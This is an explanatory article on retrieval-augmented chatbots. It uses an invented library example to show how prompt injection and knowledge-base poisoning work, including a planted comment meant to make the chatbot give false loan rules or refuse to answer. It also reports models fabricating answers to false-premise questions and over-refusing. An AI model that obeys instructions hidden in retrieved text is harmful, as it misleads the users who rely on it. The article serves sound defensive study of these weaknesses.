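# Prompt injection and confusing input in retrieval-augmented chatbots

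## How does a retrieval-augmented chatbot work, and where can its input go wrong?

A retrieval-augmented chatbot searches a collection of documents, called the knowledge base, and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Companies and public bodies use such chatbots to answer questions about their own products, rules and records. A language model alone does this badly, because its training text stops at some date and usually leaves out an organisation's private documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and its name, now usually shortened to RAG. The model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and can state without looking anything up. The term comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

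The search keeps answers current, but it also lets text written by many people into the answers, and some of that text will be wrong, outdated or hostile.

In an invented example, a patron asks a public library's help chatbot how long a DVD may be kept. The chatbot searches a knowledge base of current and earlier loan rules, event notices and patrons' website comments, and retrieves four passages. The first gives the current rule, 14 days, which is the right answer. The second, from an old leaflet that nobody took down, gives 7 days. The third advertises a film evening. The fourth is a patron's comment about the DVD shelves that includes an instruction meant to make the chatbot say DVDs have no return date.

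### From documents to the top few passages

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits every document into passages, a step that engineers call chunking. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million separate passages of 100 words each. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a trade-off in passage size, where a long passage can bury its main point and a short one can split a thought in two. If the library's document is split between a heading that contains the year and the line about DVDs, the passage with the old rule will still include the 7 days but not the year.

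An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically several hundred entries long. Training has shaped this model so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. When the patron's question arrives, the system turns it into a vector as well, and the retriever, the component that ranks passages, compares it with the stored ones. Lewis and colleagues used one encoder for passages and another for questions, and measured closeness by the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. With d(z) for the vector of passage z and q(x) for the vector of question x, the weight that their retriever gave to a passage was

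p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

Suppose the question is represented by the vector (3, 1), the current rule by (2.9, 1.0), the old rule by (3.0, 0.9) and the film evening by (0.5, 2.0). Their dot products with the question are 9.7, 9.9 and 3.5, so the old rule ranks slightly above the current one. The library has withdrawn the old rule, but this doesn't lower its score, because the score measures only closeness to the question and the old rule is still about DVD loans.

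The retriever keeps the k highest-scoring passages. The operator chooses k; Lewis and colleagues trained with 5 and with 10. Many systems then use a reranker, which compares the question with each candidate in finer detail and reorders the list. Mu and colleagues also report that combining vector search with word matching has become the mainstream approach. Lewis and colleagues' 2020 results already gave some evidence for combining them. An older word-matching method did slightly better than the trained retriever on a fact-checking test full of proper names, but worse on the other tasks.

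None of this guarantees that the selected passages are useful. In 71% of cases in the same fact-checking test, the top-ranked passage came from an article that annotators had marked as evidence, and in 90% the top ten included a passage from such an article. For about one claim in ten, the top ten therefore included nothing from the marked articles, though an unmarked article may sometimes have contained the same fact. Unless the operator sets a minimum score, a plain top-k search also returns k passages even when fewer than k are useful, which is why the results included the film evening.

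### One sequence of tokens

The system next assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers: the operator's instructions, the passages, the conversation so far and the question. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives an example context for a financial chatbot in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It contains an instruction to be helpful and concise, an earlier exchange about one company's net income, two retrieved documents, and a new question about "their" operating cash flow. The model can tell whose cash flow the user means only from the earlier exchange. A fault in any one part of the context can therefore keep the model from using the other parts correctly.

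In the original design the passages never met. The model read the question joined to one passage at a time, and the system combined the results by formula. In the simpler of the two versions that Lewis and colleagues built, the probability of an answer y was

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

with the sum running over the top k passages. Each passage counts in proportion to its retrieval weight. Suppose that only the library's two rules are in play, and that each one leads the model to its own number with certainty. The scores of 9.9 and 9.7 become weights of about 55% and 45%, and the chatbot answers "7 days". That is a bad answer, but an engineer can at least read off where it came from. In the workflow that Mu and colleagues describe, the passages and the question go into a single prompt, and the model does the combining. The weighing still takes place, somewhere in the model's internal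 computation, and nobody has written down the weights.

The model receives this prompt as one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits text into. Reserved tokens give chat models some help in telling the parts apart by marking where a user's turn or the assistant's turn begins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these tokens as structural delimiters that the model learns to parse. Each model family has its own token sequences for the same role, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents. Operators often add their own headings and labels.

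These markers are supposed to show which text takes priority. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the operator's instructions should outrank the user's messages, and outside material, such as a web page, should inform the model without commanding it. But a marker is one more token in the sequence, and the model tends to follow it because of its training. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model makes no distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. A database engine, by contrast, can process the two differently, so that it never executes data as a command. In the library's chatbot, the operator's rules, the 14-day passage and the instruction in the comment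 all reach the model as the same kind of material, distinguished only by wording and formatting. Why a model would obey the comment depends on how developers train it.

### Passages against parametric knowledge

The model writes its answer token by token, drawing on both the retrieved passages and the knowledge stored in its parameters. Lewis and colleagues gave their system the name Hemingway and had it write a quiz-show clue. As the system began the title of each novel, it gave the most weight to the passage that mentioned that novel. After the title's first token, the weights evened out, apparently because the model could finish the title from memory. On Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions, the system answered 11.8% correctly even when no retrieved passage contained the answer, whereas a program that only copies phrases from passages would have scored zero.

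A second experiment showed how much the retrieved passages could affect the answers. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one, using a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. With the 2016 copy, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, but only 4% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2018 copy, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders and 12% of the 2016 leaders. They presented this as a strength, since an operator can update the chatbot by replacing its documents, without retraining the model. The result equally shows a risk, because anyone who can change the documents can change the answers without touching the model. The experiment used a single question template and a model that is tiny by present standards, so its exact percentages don't apply to current chatbots.

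The library's model was probably trained on the loan rules of many other libraries, and might answer "three weeks" if it had no passages. With them, it has to reconcile 14 days, 7 days and what it learned in training. Researchers call a disagreement between two passages, or between a passage and parametric knowledge, a knowledge conflict.

### Three places where the input can fail

The patron's question can itself cause problems. A typing error shifts the question's vector, and the retriever may then return passages on another subject. The patron may also leave out a detail. If the library lends DVDs to schools for longer than to individuals, a question about the loan period has two right answers unless the patron says who is borrowing. Or the patron may assume something untrue, for example by asking how to get back the deposit on a DVD when the library charges none.

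Even when the question is clear, the chatbot can retrieve bad evidence, such as the leaflet's 7-day figure. The knowledge base might also lack the current rule, or the passage containing it might rank just too low to be retrieved.

If the model relies on the leaflet, it gives the wrong loan period, and the harm is limited to that error. The comment works only if the model follows it as an instruction instead of treating it as evidence, but the harm can then extend beyond the loan period. An instruction could make the chatbot recommend a fraudulent website, hide a source or stop answering.

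Abstention means declining to answer, with or without giving the reason, and it can be the best response available. Lewis and colleagues' test questions included one about the weather in Volcano, California, which an old copy of an encyclopedia cannot settle. They noted that where Wikipedia falls short, their system could use its parametric knowledge to produce a reasonable response. For today's weather, a reasonable-sounding response is worse than none. The library's chatbot, however, has the 14-day rule in its input, so if it declines to answer, something has gone wrong. An attacker may want to cause this failure. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists making a system refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions as one of three attacker goals, along with steering its output and extracting protected information.

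### Injection, poisoning and accident

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend it to follow. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction into the chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction arrives in material that the system reads, such as the patron's comment. NIST points out that the user is often the victim of indirect injection.

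Knowledge-base poisoning means planting documents so that the retriever returns them and they change the answer. These documents may contain instructions, but a false statement without any, such as a forged rule allowing 60 days, can also work. According to Mu and colleagues, a planted text must resemble the target question closely enough to reach the top k, and once in the context, it must override the answer the model would otherwise have given.

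The literature uses "indirect prompt injection" and "poisoning" for overlapping sets of attacks. NIST lists knowledge-base poisoning as a technique of indirect prompt injection. Xu and colleagues sort attacks by the first point at which the attacker acts, so they count a planted document as poisoning even when it carries an instruction. Of the 64 attack studies in their survey, 42 fall under poisoning and one under the exploitation of retrieved text. Several of the 42 rely on hidden instructions, so these counts don't show how much such instructions matter. The comment in the library example is an indirect prompt injection. It is also poisoning if its writer worded it so that questions about DVDs would retrieve it.

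Input often goes wrong without an attacker. The table gives one accident and one attack for each of the three places. The cases, like the library, are invented.

| Where the input fails | By accident | On purpose | What the patron may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | The patron leaves out which kind of loan the question concerns | A user types an instruction meant to override the library's rules | A loan period that does not apply |
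| The evidence | An old leaflet stays in the knowledge base | Someone plants a forged rule | "7 days" |
| Instructions inside the evidence | The knowledge base includes a staff handbook in which managers ask employees to send loan questions to the front desk | Someone plants a comment meant to stop the chatbot from answering | A referral to the front desk and no loan period |

Security lists give most prominence to the attacks. In August, OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, published its latest list of the ten most serious risks for language-model applications. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, although it would have missed the top ten in a ranking by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says teams work hard to prevent injection,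 so fewer successful attacks reach the public record. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare. OWASP names ambiguous prompts as one cause of misinformation, which ranks only seventh on the list but is among the top threats by number of incidents.

A patron who reads "7 days" cannot tell which column of the table the answer came from, but the library needs to know because each cause needs a different fix. If the cause is a forgotten leaflet, staff should date their documents and delete those they have replaced. Dates offer little protection against a forger, who can write a recent one, so in that case the library has to control who may add documents and check where each came from. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would miss both the leaflet and the forgery, since neither contains any. Xu and colleagues likewise note that detecting prompt injection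 and training models to resist it can help once a text has reached the model, but that neither by itself keeps planted documents out of the knowledge base. A filter may help with the comment, but OWASP advises operators to assume that an instruction will eventually get through and to limit in advance what the model is permitted to do.

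## What do misspelled, reworded and padded questions do to the answer?

Suppose the library's patron types "How long can I keep a DBD?" A librarian would guess "DVD", but in the chatbot the typo can change which passages the retriever returns. The language model reads the same question and can also misinterpret it, even when those passages include the current loan rule.

A query perturbation changes a question's wording but keeps its meaning. In *QE-RAG*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested separately how an error in the question affects the search for passages and the model's reading. They gave two models the corrupted question with the passages retrieved for the clean one, then the clean question with the passages retrieved for the corrupted one. Both combinations produced better answers than using the corrupted question for both steps, and using the clean question for both worked best.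 The error had therefore harmed both the search and the reading.

### A misspelled word in keyword search and vector search

Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, and gives rare words more weight. No passage contains "DBD", so that word adds nothing to any score and the ranking depends on "long" and "keep". A notice about how long the library keeps lost property may rank first. Vector search doesn't need an exact match, but a misspelled word often breaks into tokens that seldom occur together in ordinary text. It's hard to predict how far this moves the question's vector. If the patron had mistyped "can" instead, keyword search would have ranked the passages almost as it would for the correctly spelled question, because common words carry little weight, but the vector would still have shifted somewhat.

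In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) tested two vector retrievers, BGE and Contriever, and two versions of BM25, a standard keyword method. The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA (where an answer needs facts from several passages) and BioASQ (a biomedical set). A program put typos into 10% or 25% of the words by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote the questions in a more formal tone or padded them with related but useless detail. Padding lengthened one question about the date of the Cannes film festival from 8 words to 42.

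The table gives recall, the percentage of relevant passages that reached the top five, for BGE and the version of BM25 that ignores titles.

| Questions | Search | Original | More formal | Padded | Typos in 10% of words | Typos in 25% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Vector | 72 | 69 | 67 | 63 | 48 |
| HotpotQA | Keyword | 61 | 54 | 45 | 54 | 42 |
| Natural Questions | Vector | 65 | 62 | 55 | 50 | 34 |
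| Natural Questions | Keyword | 36 | 33 | 24 | 26 | 17 |
| BioASQ | Vector | 36 | 35 | 33 | 30 | 28 |
| BioASQ | Keyword | 45 | 38 | 25 | 36 | 30 |

Perçin and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that keyword search is more robust to typos. With typos in a quarter of the words, BM25, the keyword method, lost 31% of its recall on HotpotQA and BGE lost 34%. On Natural Questions, BM25 lost fewer percentage points only because it started so low, and it lost a larger share of its recall, 52% against 47%. On BioASQ, BM25 lost more by both measures.

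Padding had a clearer effect, reducing recall on BioASQ by 45% for BM25 but only 8% for BGE. Each added word gives keyword search another chance to match an irrelevant passage. Measured with a separate embedding model, padding changed the questions' vectors more than typos did, but it reduced the performance of vector search less, presumably because the added detail stayed on the subject.

Very light misspelling may have no measurable effect. *RAFT* (2026), which describes a retrieval system for technical troubleshooting, reports a test that swapped neighbouring letters in 2% of the longer words. The hit rate changed by at most about 0.3 percentage points for both the new system and ordinary RAG. Those queries contain an initial fault report and later updates, so a few garbled words probably leave plenty to match, whereas the patron's question has only seven words.

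### From the search to the final answer

Zhang and colleagues measured how such errors affect the answers. Their benchmark includes three kinds of entry error: hitting a neighbouring key, misspelling a word, and confusing letters that look alike, as software may do when it reads handwriting. They put these errors into 20% or 40% of the questions in six datasets. TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA and WebQuestions mostly ask for single facts, while HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA require combining several. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

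Ordinary RAG averaged 41.8 with clean questions, 38.0 when 20% of them were corrupted and 34.4 when 40% were. These averages understate the effect on each corrupted question because most questions in both corrupted runs were still clean. Dividing the loss by the share of corrupted questions gives a drop of about 19 points per corrupted question, nearly half the clean score.

To find out where such losses arise, Perçin and colleagues paired each retriever with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They also ran the models with no passages and with only the correct ones. Typos did great damage when the models had no passages, but the models mostly recovered when given the correct ones, especially when only 10% of the words had typos. This suggests that typos do much of their harm by making the search worse.

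They then measured how closely changes in the final answers correlated with changes at each stage. With BGE and Llama 3.1 on Natural Questions, when 25% of the words had typos, the correlation was 0.40 with changes in retrieval but only 0.03 with changes in the answers the model gave from the correct passages. For padded questions on BioASQ the pattern reversed, with 0.05 for retrieval and 0.35 for answering from the correct passages. Padding a medical question apparently confuses the model even when the search succeeds. These correlations don't show what share of the loss each stage caused. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation, so most of the change in individual answers remains unexplained.

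Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, changed questions and documents together. They generated 48,322 questions from company filings, economic surveys and reports on US housing programmes, and tested nine models on 6,000 questions. Their changes to the questions included typos, synonyms, altered grammar and irrelevant additions. They also reworded the passages, deleted the answer from them, or used whatever a real search returned. The overall score averages over every pairing of a question version q′ with a document version d′:

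overall robustness = (1 / (|Q| · |D|)) · Σ Σ f(q′, d′)

Here |Q| and |D| are the numbers of versions, and f is 1 if the model responds correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If the model has the information from neither the passage nor its training, reporting that it is missing can be a correct response.

All nine models scored lower when only the documents changed than when only the question did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.438 for documents and 0.645 for questions. Typing errors may matter more than the question scores suggest, because Zeng and colleagues always supplied the correct passage and so did not measure how a bad question affects the search. On the other hand, the changes did not necessarily cause all of GPT-4.1's errors on the other 35% of questions, since it may have got some of those wrong with the original wording too. Among the changes to questions, those to whole words, such as typos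 and synonyms, did the most damage.

### Answers that depend on the phrasing

In some newer systems the model decides whether to search, so the wording of a question can also affect whether it retrieves anything. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) had 12 people rewrite 600 questions without changing their meaning. With a 32-billion-parameter model, these rewrites reversed the decision to search in up to 55% of cases. Spelling errors inserted by a program cut the reasoning model QwQ-32B's accuracy on questions that need several facts from 63.4% to 50.6%.

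The human rewrites sometimes did as much harm as the spelling errors. They were shorter than the originals and often left out cues, and small differences grew from one search to the next. One question asked which of two films had the director who was born first. By its fourth search the model was looking for the director of a Korean film, though neither version of the question mentioned Korea. Jang and colleagues also found that larger models answered more questions correctly but were no more robust to rewording.

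Even a system that always searches can give two patrons different answers to the same question. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) study what they call prompt multiplicity, where a model's answers to individual questions change between equivalent prompts but its overall accuracy barely does. Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% on a medical multiple-choice test. Reordering the options moved that score by less than a percentage point but changed the model's answer to about 60% of the questions.

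Ganesh and colleagues count a question as consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produce the same answer at least 80% of the time. When they added passages from Wikipedia, more answers became consistently correct, but many consistent errors turned into answers that depended on the phrasing. One question was about the year a bar owner retired. Without retrieval, the model mostly chose 1992, which is wrong. With retrieval, some paraphrases brought up a document with the correct year, 1989, and the model chose it, but it stayed with 1992 when the paraphrase missed the document. The chance that two paraphrases led to the same answer fell from 0.82 to 0.45.

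A chatbot that is sometimes right is more accurate than one that is always wrong, but its errors are harder to find. An operator who tries only one phrasing may see the correct answer and never learn that another phrasing produces a wrong one.

The search seems to be responsible, though the evidence is uneven. On Wiki-FACTOR, the dataset with the bar owner, rephrasing could change the retrieved document for 73% of the questions where Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers depended on the phrasing, compared with 27% of those it consistently answered correctly. On the fact-checking set FEVER, the figures were much closer, at 93% and 88%. The experiment used keyword search, older models and multiple-choice answers. Ganesh and colleagues also didn't check whether the automatic paraphrases kept the original meaning, so faulty paraphrases may account for some of the instability.

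### When to correct or rewrite the question

An operator can make the retriever more tolerant of errors or repair the question before the search. Zhang and colleagues tried both. They trained a retriever on HotpotQA questions, 20% of them corrupted, so that the vector of a corrupted question would lie close to the right passage and far from wrong ones. Training minimised the quantity

L = −log [ exp(sim(q′, d⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(q′, d⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(q′, d⁻)/τ) ) ]

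where q′ is the vector of the corrupted question, d⁺ that of the right passage and each d⁻ that of a wrong one. The function sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the constant τ sets how strongly differences in closeness count. L approaches zero when the right passage is closest by a wide margin.

They then trained a language model to correct the question using retrieved passages, which can supply the spelling of an unfamiliar name. The system answers the corrected question. With 20% of questions corrupted, the tolerant retriever alone raised the average score from 38.0 to 39.1, and adding correction raised it to 40.2. By the same division as before, corrupting a question then lowered its score by about 11 points instead of 19. The average on clean questions also rose slightly, from 41.8 to 42.3.

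Simply asking a language model to correct the question did much worse. The average for questions that had no errors fell from 41.8 to 27.9. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, in which the model replaces unusual wording with more common, fluent wording and so changes what the user asked. Their models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. A stronger model would probably overcorrect less, but it could still wrongly change a product name that is newer than its training data.

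Ordinary spellcheckers have a similar weakness. Perçin and colleagues note that spellcheckers often flag "agentic", a word that recently became popular in discussions of AI. If the library lends Kobo e-readers, a spellchecker that changes "Kobo" to "Kobe" introduces an error into a correct question. The library could reduce this risk by exempting words in its own documents from correction.

Many operators have a model rewrite every question before the search. Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, tested this practice with a score that is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the search results. Rewriting lowered the score by 9.0% on financial questions and made no significant difference on scientific claims. It raised the score by 5.1% on questions about COVID-19, but there were only 50 of these, so the gain is uncertain.

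About 95% of the rewrites replaced at least one word, whether they helped or not. The effect depended on whether the new words were closer to those in the documents. A question about "2019-nCoV" did far better once the rewrite used "COVID-19", the usual name in the collection. In a question about transferring stock into a retirement account, the rewrite replaced "transfer" with "rollover", a word that the relevant document never uses, and the document dropped out of the top ten. Another rewrite turned a question about personal finance into one about e-commerce. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that rewriting helps most where questions and evidence differ most in wording.

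Harmful rewrites are hard to predict. Kotte trained a simple classifier to spot them, but it did not reliably improve on never rewriting, even with information that a live system would lack. A more cautious instruction, which told the model to preserve technical terms and add no new constraints, reduced the share of harmful rewrites on the financial questions from 35% to 24%. Kotte recommends leaving questions unchanged by default in fields with a stable vocabulary. An operator who still wants to add to the question could use Query2Doc, which *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* describes. It generates a short text from the question and searches with both, so the user's own words stay in the search.

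## What happens when a question is ambiguous, rests on a false premise or makes no sense?

A correctly spelled question can still lack a single correct answer. If a patron asks for the return of a DVD deposit that the library never charged, the chatbot has to notice the mistake and correct it. A spellchecker or a better search won't help. Questions with other defects need different replies, so a chatbot that refuses every doubtful question also serves its users badly.

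### Six defects and the replies they need

The examples in this table are invented.

| Defect | Example | What is wrong | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "How long can I keep a reader?" | The library lends e-readers, and also simplified books for language learners, which it calls readers | Give the loan period for each |
| Underspecified | "How long can I keep a DVD?" | Schools may keep DVDs longer than individuals | Ask who is borrowing, or give both periods |
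| False premise | "How do I get back the deposit on a DVD?" | The library charges no deposit | Say that there is no deposit |
| Self-contradictory | "Which of the DVDs that nobody may take home can I take home?" | The two conditions exclude each other | Point out the contradiction and ask what the patron wants |
| Nonsensical | "How many Tuesdays does a DVD weigh?" | No reading gives the question a meaning | Say that the question is unclear and invite another |
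| Not covered | "Will a DVD from Japan play on the library's machines?" | The question has an answer, but no document gives it | Say that the documents don't cover it and refer the patron to staff |

An ambiguous question contains words with more than one meaning, while an underspecified question has clear words but is missing a detail. Researchers often treat the two as the same. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) gives "Who was the Prime Minister in 1956?" as an example of an underspecified question, because it names no country. The paper cites earlier work on ambiguity, including AmbigQA (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), which is about answering ambiguous questions.

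A false premise conflicts with a fact outside the question, so the chatbot needs the library's rules to detect it. If the documents never mention deposits, the chatbot should say so rather than claim that there is no deposit. A contradiction is visible in the question itself. It differs from nonsense because each half of the question makes sense alone.

Some questions look underspecified only when read in isolation. "And for schools?" is clear after a question about DVD loans. To measure how much the earlier conversation helps the search, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026), in *MTRAG-UN*, compared searching with the user's last message alone and with a version rewritten by a language model. Rewriting raised their best retriever's recall in the top five passages from 39% to 52% for questions that depended on earlier turns, and from 40% to 46% for self-contained questions. A chatbot should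 therefore use the conversation before it asks the patron for a missing detail.

When the detail really is missing, the best reply depends on how many answers are possible. In Rosenthal and colleagues' model replies, the chatbot briefly describes each option when there are two or three, only lists them when there are about four to eight, and asks what kind of thing the user means when there are more. It always ends by asking for the missing information. For the DVD question, the chatbot could give the periods for individuals and schools and ask which applies.

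### How retrieval can make a bad question look answerable

Vector search returns the k passages nearest to any query, even gibberish such as "asdjkl123" (an example from Peng and colleagues), unless the operator has set a minimum score. The language model then receives the meaningless question with several well-written passages on some topic, such as overdue fees, and may well explain that topic.

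Keyword search has an advantage when the input is random letters, because they match no passage. That advantage disappears with a nonsensical question made of real words, such as "How many Tuesdays does a DVD weigh?", which shares a word with every passage about DVDs.

Measurements cover false premises more than gibberish, and they show that retrieval can help or harm. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) generated questions from Wikipedia sentences and gave about 200 of them a false premise by changing a detail such as a surname or a date. Eight models answered with and without five retrieved documents. The prompt encouraged them to reply "I don't know" or to label a question as resting on a false premise.

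GPT-5 identified 24% of the false premises without documents and 50.5% with them, and GPT-5 mini rose from 8% to 35%. But GPT-4.1 mini fell from 10% to 1.5%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 12.2% to 5%. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 also got worse, but their high starting scores were not very informative because both models tended to label any question a false-premise question. The larger GPT-4.1 identified only 2.8% with documents, though it correctly answered 82.5% of the single-fact questions that had no false premise.

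One of the spoiled questions asks which geological formation in Peru contains a certain fossil. A document about the fossil presumably names the formation and places it in another country. A model can use that document to correct the question, or it can answer with the formation's name and overlook the country. That would explain why the same documents helped some models and harmed others.

A chatbot may also try to answer a question that its knowledge base doesn't cover. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) sorted test cases by whether the supplied text contained enough information for an answer. Strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did very well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't.

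### Tests made from the operator's own documents

A general list of bad questions tells the library little, because the chatbot may refuse them only for lack of a matching passage. Peng and colleagues therefore designed UAEval4RAG, a framework that generates unanswerable requests from whatever knowledge base it is given. It has six categories, which only partly match those in the table above:

- underspecified requests
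- requests with a false presupposition, which is another name for a false premise
- nonsensical requests
- modality-limited requests, which ask for something like a photo from a chatbot that handles only text
- safety-concerned requests, which ask for something harmful
- out-of-database requests, which are relevant to the documents but have no answer in them

For the first five categories, the program picks a passage at random. A language model reads it together with the category's definition and some examples, writes a request, and explains why the request fits. The program then uses a second prompt to check the result and discards requests that fail.

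Out-of-database requests need a different method, because nobody can tell from one passage what the whole collection lacks. The program extracts key phrases from the knowledge base, looks up recent news about them, and has a model write a question and answer from each article. It then searches the knowledge base with each question. If the six closest passages don't yield the answer, the question counts as out-of-database.

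Three of the researchers checked 100 generated requests for each of two datasets and judged that 92% fitted their category. Some labels are still doubtful. For example, one request labelled nonsensical asks how long all 22 million residents of Beijing would need to walk to Shanghai. According to the explanation, this is absurd because they would have to do it in a single day, but the question doesn't mention that limit. A chatbot that gave a sensible estimate of the walking time would fail the test.

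In the main experiments, each system received 600 unanswerable requests, 100 per category, and 500 ordinary questions. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, decided whether each response to an unanswerable request was acceptable. If the request rested on a false premise, for example, the system could refuse or correct the mistake. Peng and colleagues also judged 150 responses themselves, and the three models they tried as judges agreed with them 81% to 84% of the time.

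The next table gives the percentage of acceptable responses for three models, all from 2024 or earlier. The first figure in each cell is for TriviaQA and the second for MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

| Category | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | 17 / 45 | 30 / 70 | 34 / 50 |
| False presupposition | 81 / 77 | 94 / 93 | 74 / 73 |
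| Nonsensical | 46 / 58 | 79 / 83 | 51 / 68 |
| Modality-limited | 32 / 42 | 88 / 90 | 16 / 40 |
| Safety-concerned | 58 / 52 | 76 / 94 | 54 / 56 |
| Out-of-database | 81 / 85 | 95 / 97 | 77 / 79 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that underspecified requests were the hardest for every model. Their figures support this for Claude, and for GPT-4o on TriviaQA. In the other three cases, the models did worse on modality-limited requests. The grading may also have made underspecified requests look harder than they were. An outright refusal is acceptable under the written criteria, but an example in the judge's instructions marks "I don't know" as unacceptable because the model should have asked for clarification.

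False premises look easy in Peng and colleagues' test and very hard in Do and colleagues' test. This is probably because Peng and colleagues accept any refusal, while Do and colleagues count "I don't know" as a question not attempted and use false premises that are easy to miss, such as a changed surname.

### Components and prompts

Peng and colleagues tested 27 combinations of embedding model, search method, reranker and question rewriting on TriviaQA and MuSiQue, using GPT-4o to write all the answers. No combination had the best score on both datasets, where the score weighs correct answers against acceptable refusals. The share of acceptable responses ranged from 43% to 59% on TriviaQA and from 49% to 65% on MuSiQue.

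In the full results, adding GPT-4o as a reranker to plain vector search increased the share of acceptable responses but reduced the share of correct answers to ordinary questions in all six comparisons. With OpenAI's embedding model on MuSiQue, for example, acceptable responses rose from 57% to 65% while correct answers fell from 44% to 35%. This is probably because the reranker discarded passages it rated as irrelevant, which left the model with less material for any answer.

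A separate comparison tested one set-up on four datasets, adding HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The share of acceptable responses was 49% on TriviaQA, 57% on MuSiQue and about 62% on the other two. Part of the difference came from harmful requests. The system handled 38% of these acceptably on MuSiQue, where the knowledge base held an average of 4.0 related passages per question, and 60% on HotpotQA, where the average was 2.4. Peng and colleagues suggest that the system often rejected harmful requests because it found too little information, so some of these rejections did not reflect caution.

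The prompt affected the results more than the components did. The researchers compared a plain prompt with a longer one that described the defects and told the model how to respond to each. In four set-ups, the longer prompt raised the share of acceptable responses by 24 to 36 percentage points, in one case from 49% to 85%. On TriviaQA, it barely changed the share of correct answers to ordinary questions. On MuSiQue, that share fell considerably, by 5 points in one set-up and 14 in the other.

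A third prompt told the model to use only the retrieved passages and to refuse if they held no answer. It produced a similar share of acceptable responses, but correct answers fell by about 13 points on TriviaQA and 33 on MuSiQue, where one set-up answered only 16% of ordinary questions correctly. The library would do better to describe the defects than to demand refusals. The longer prompt had an unfair advantage because it named nearly the same categories as the test. But its success shows that GPT-4o could recognise many defective questions that it answered under the plain prompt.

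### Results from newer models

Underspecified questions remain difficult. Rosenthal and colleagues tested 13 openly available models, including GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, on conversations in six subject areas. They prompted the models to ask for more information when a question was underspecified, but scores on such questions were consistently low because the models tended to assume one plausible meaning and answer that. The grading was also strict, giving no credit to a model that mentioned the missing detail without asking for it.

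Most models still did worse on questions that the documents couldn't answer than on answerable ones, but DeepSeek-V3 and the two GPT-OSS models frequently responded with some form of "I don't know". No model had handled unanswerable questions well in this test's predecessor.

Current models differ more in how well they handle nonsensical questions. Arena, a website that compares AI models, published Peter Gostev's BullshitBench v2, a test of 100 questions that combine real technical terms into nonsense. The models had to recognize the nonsense without retrieved passages. Across 88 configurations, the share of questions that a model clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 91%, the open model Qwen 3.5 rejected 78%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each rejected 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, and the judges agreed with each other only about 80%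 of the time, but neither fact could account for such a wide range.

Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably help, and it made the results worse for several model families. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches a model to solve whatever problem it receives, so the model uses the extra reasoning to build an answer instead of checking whether the question makes sense.

Models of similar size also differ widely in how they handle false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a test of a small model that runs on the user's own device. The model made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that doesn't exist. That was 43 percentage points more than a comparable Gemma model and 56 more than a comparable Llama model. The on-device model refused fewer than 1% of 150 answerable questions, so its users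 would seldom see it decline anything. Such large differences between small models suggest that training matters a great deal, which Arena also concluded about nonsense questions.

There is little evidence on self-contradictory questions. Peng and colleagues have no category for them, and results for false premises may not apply to them. A contradiction should be easier to detect than a false premise because detecting it requires no outside facts, but this is a guess. An operator who expects such questions should write some and test the chatbot on them.

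### Answering a different question

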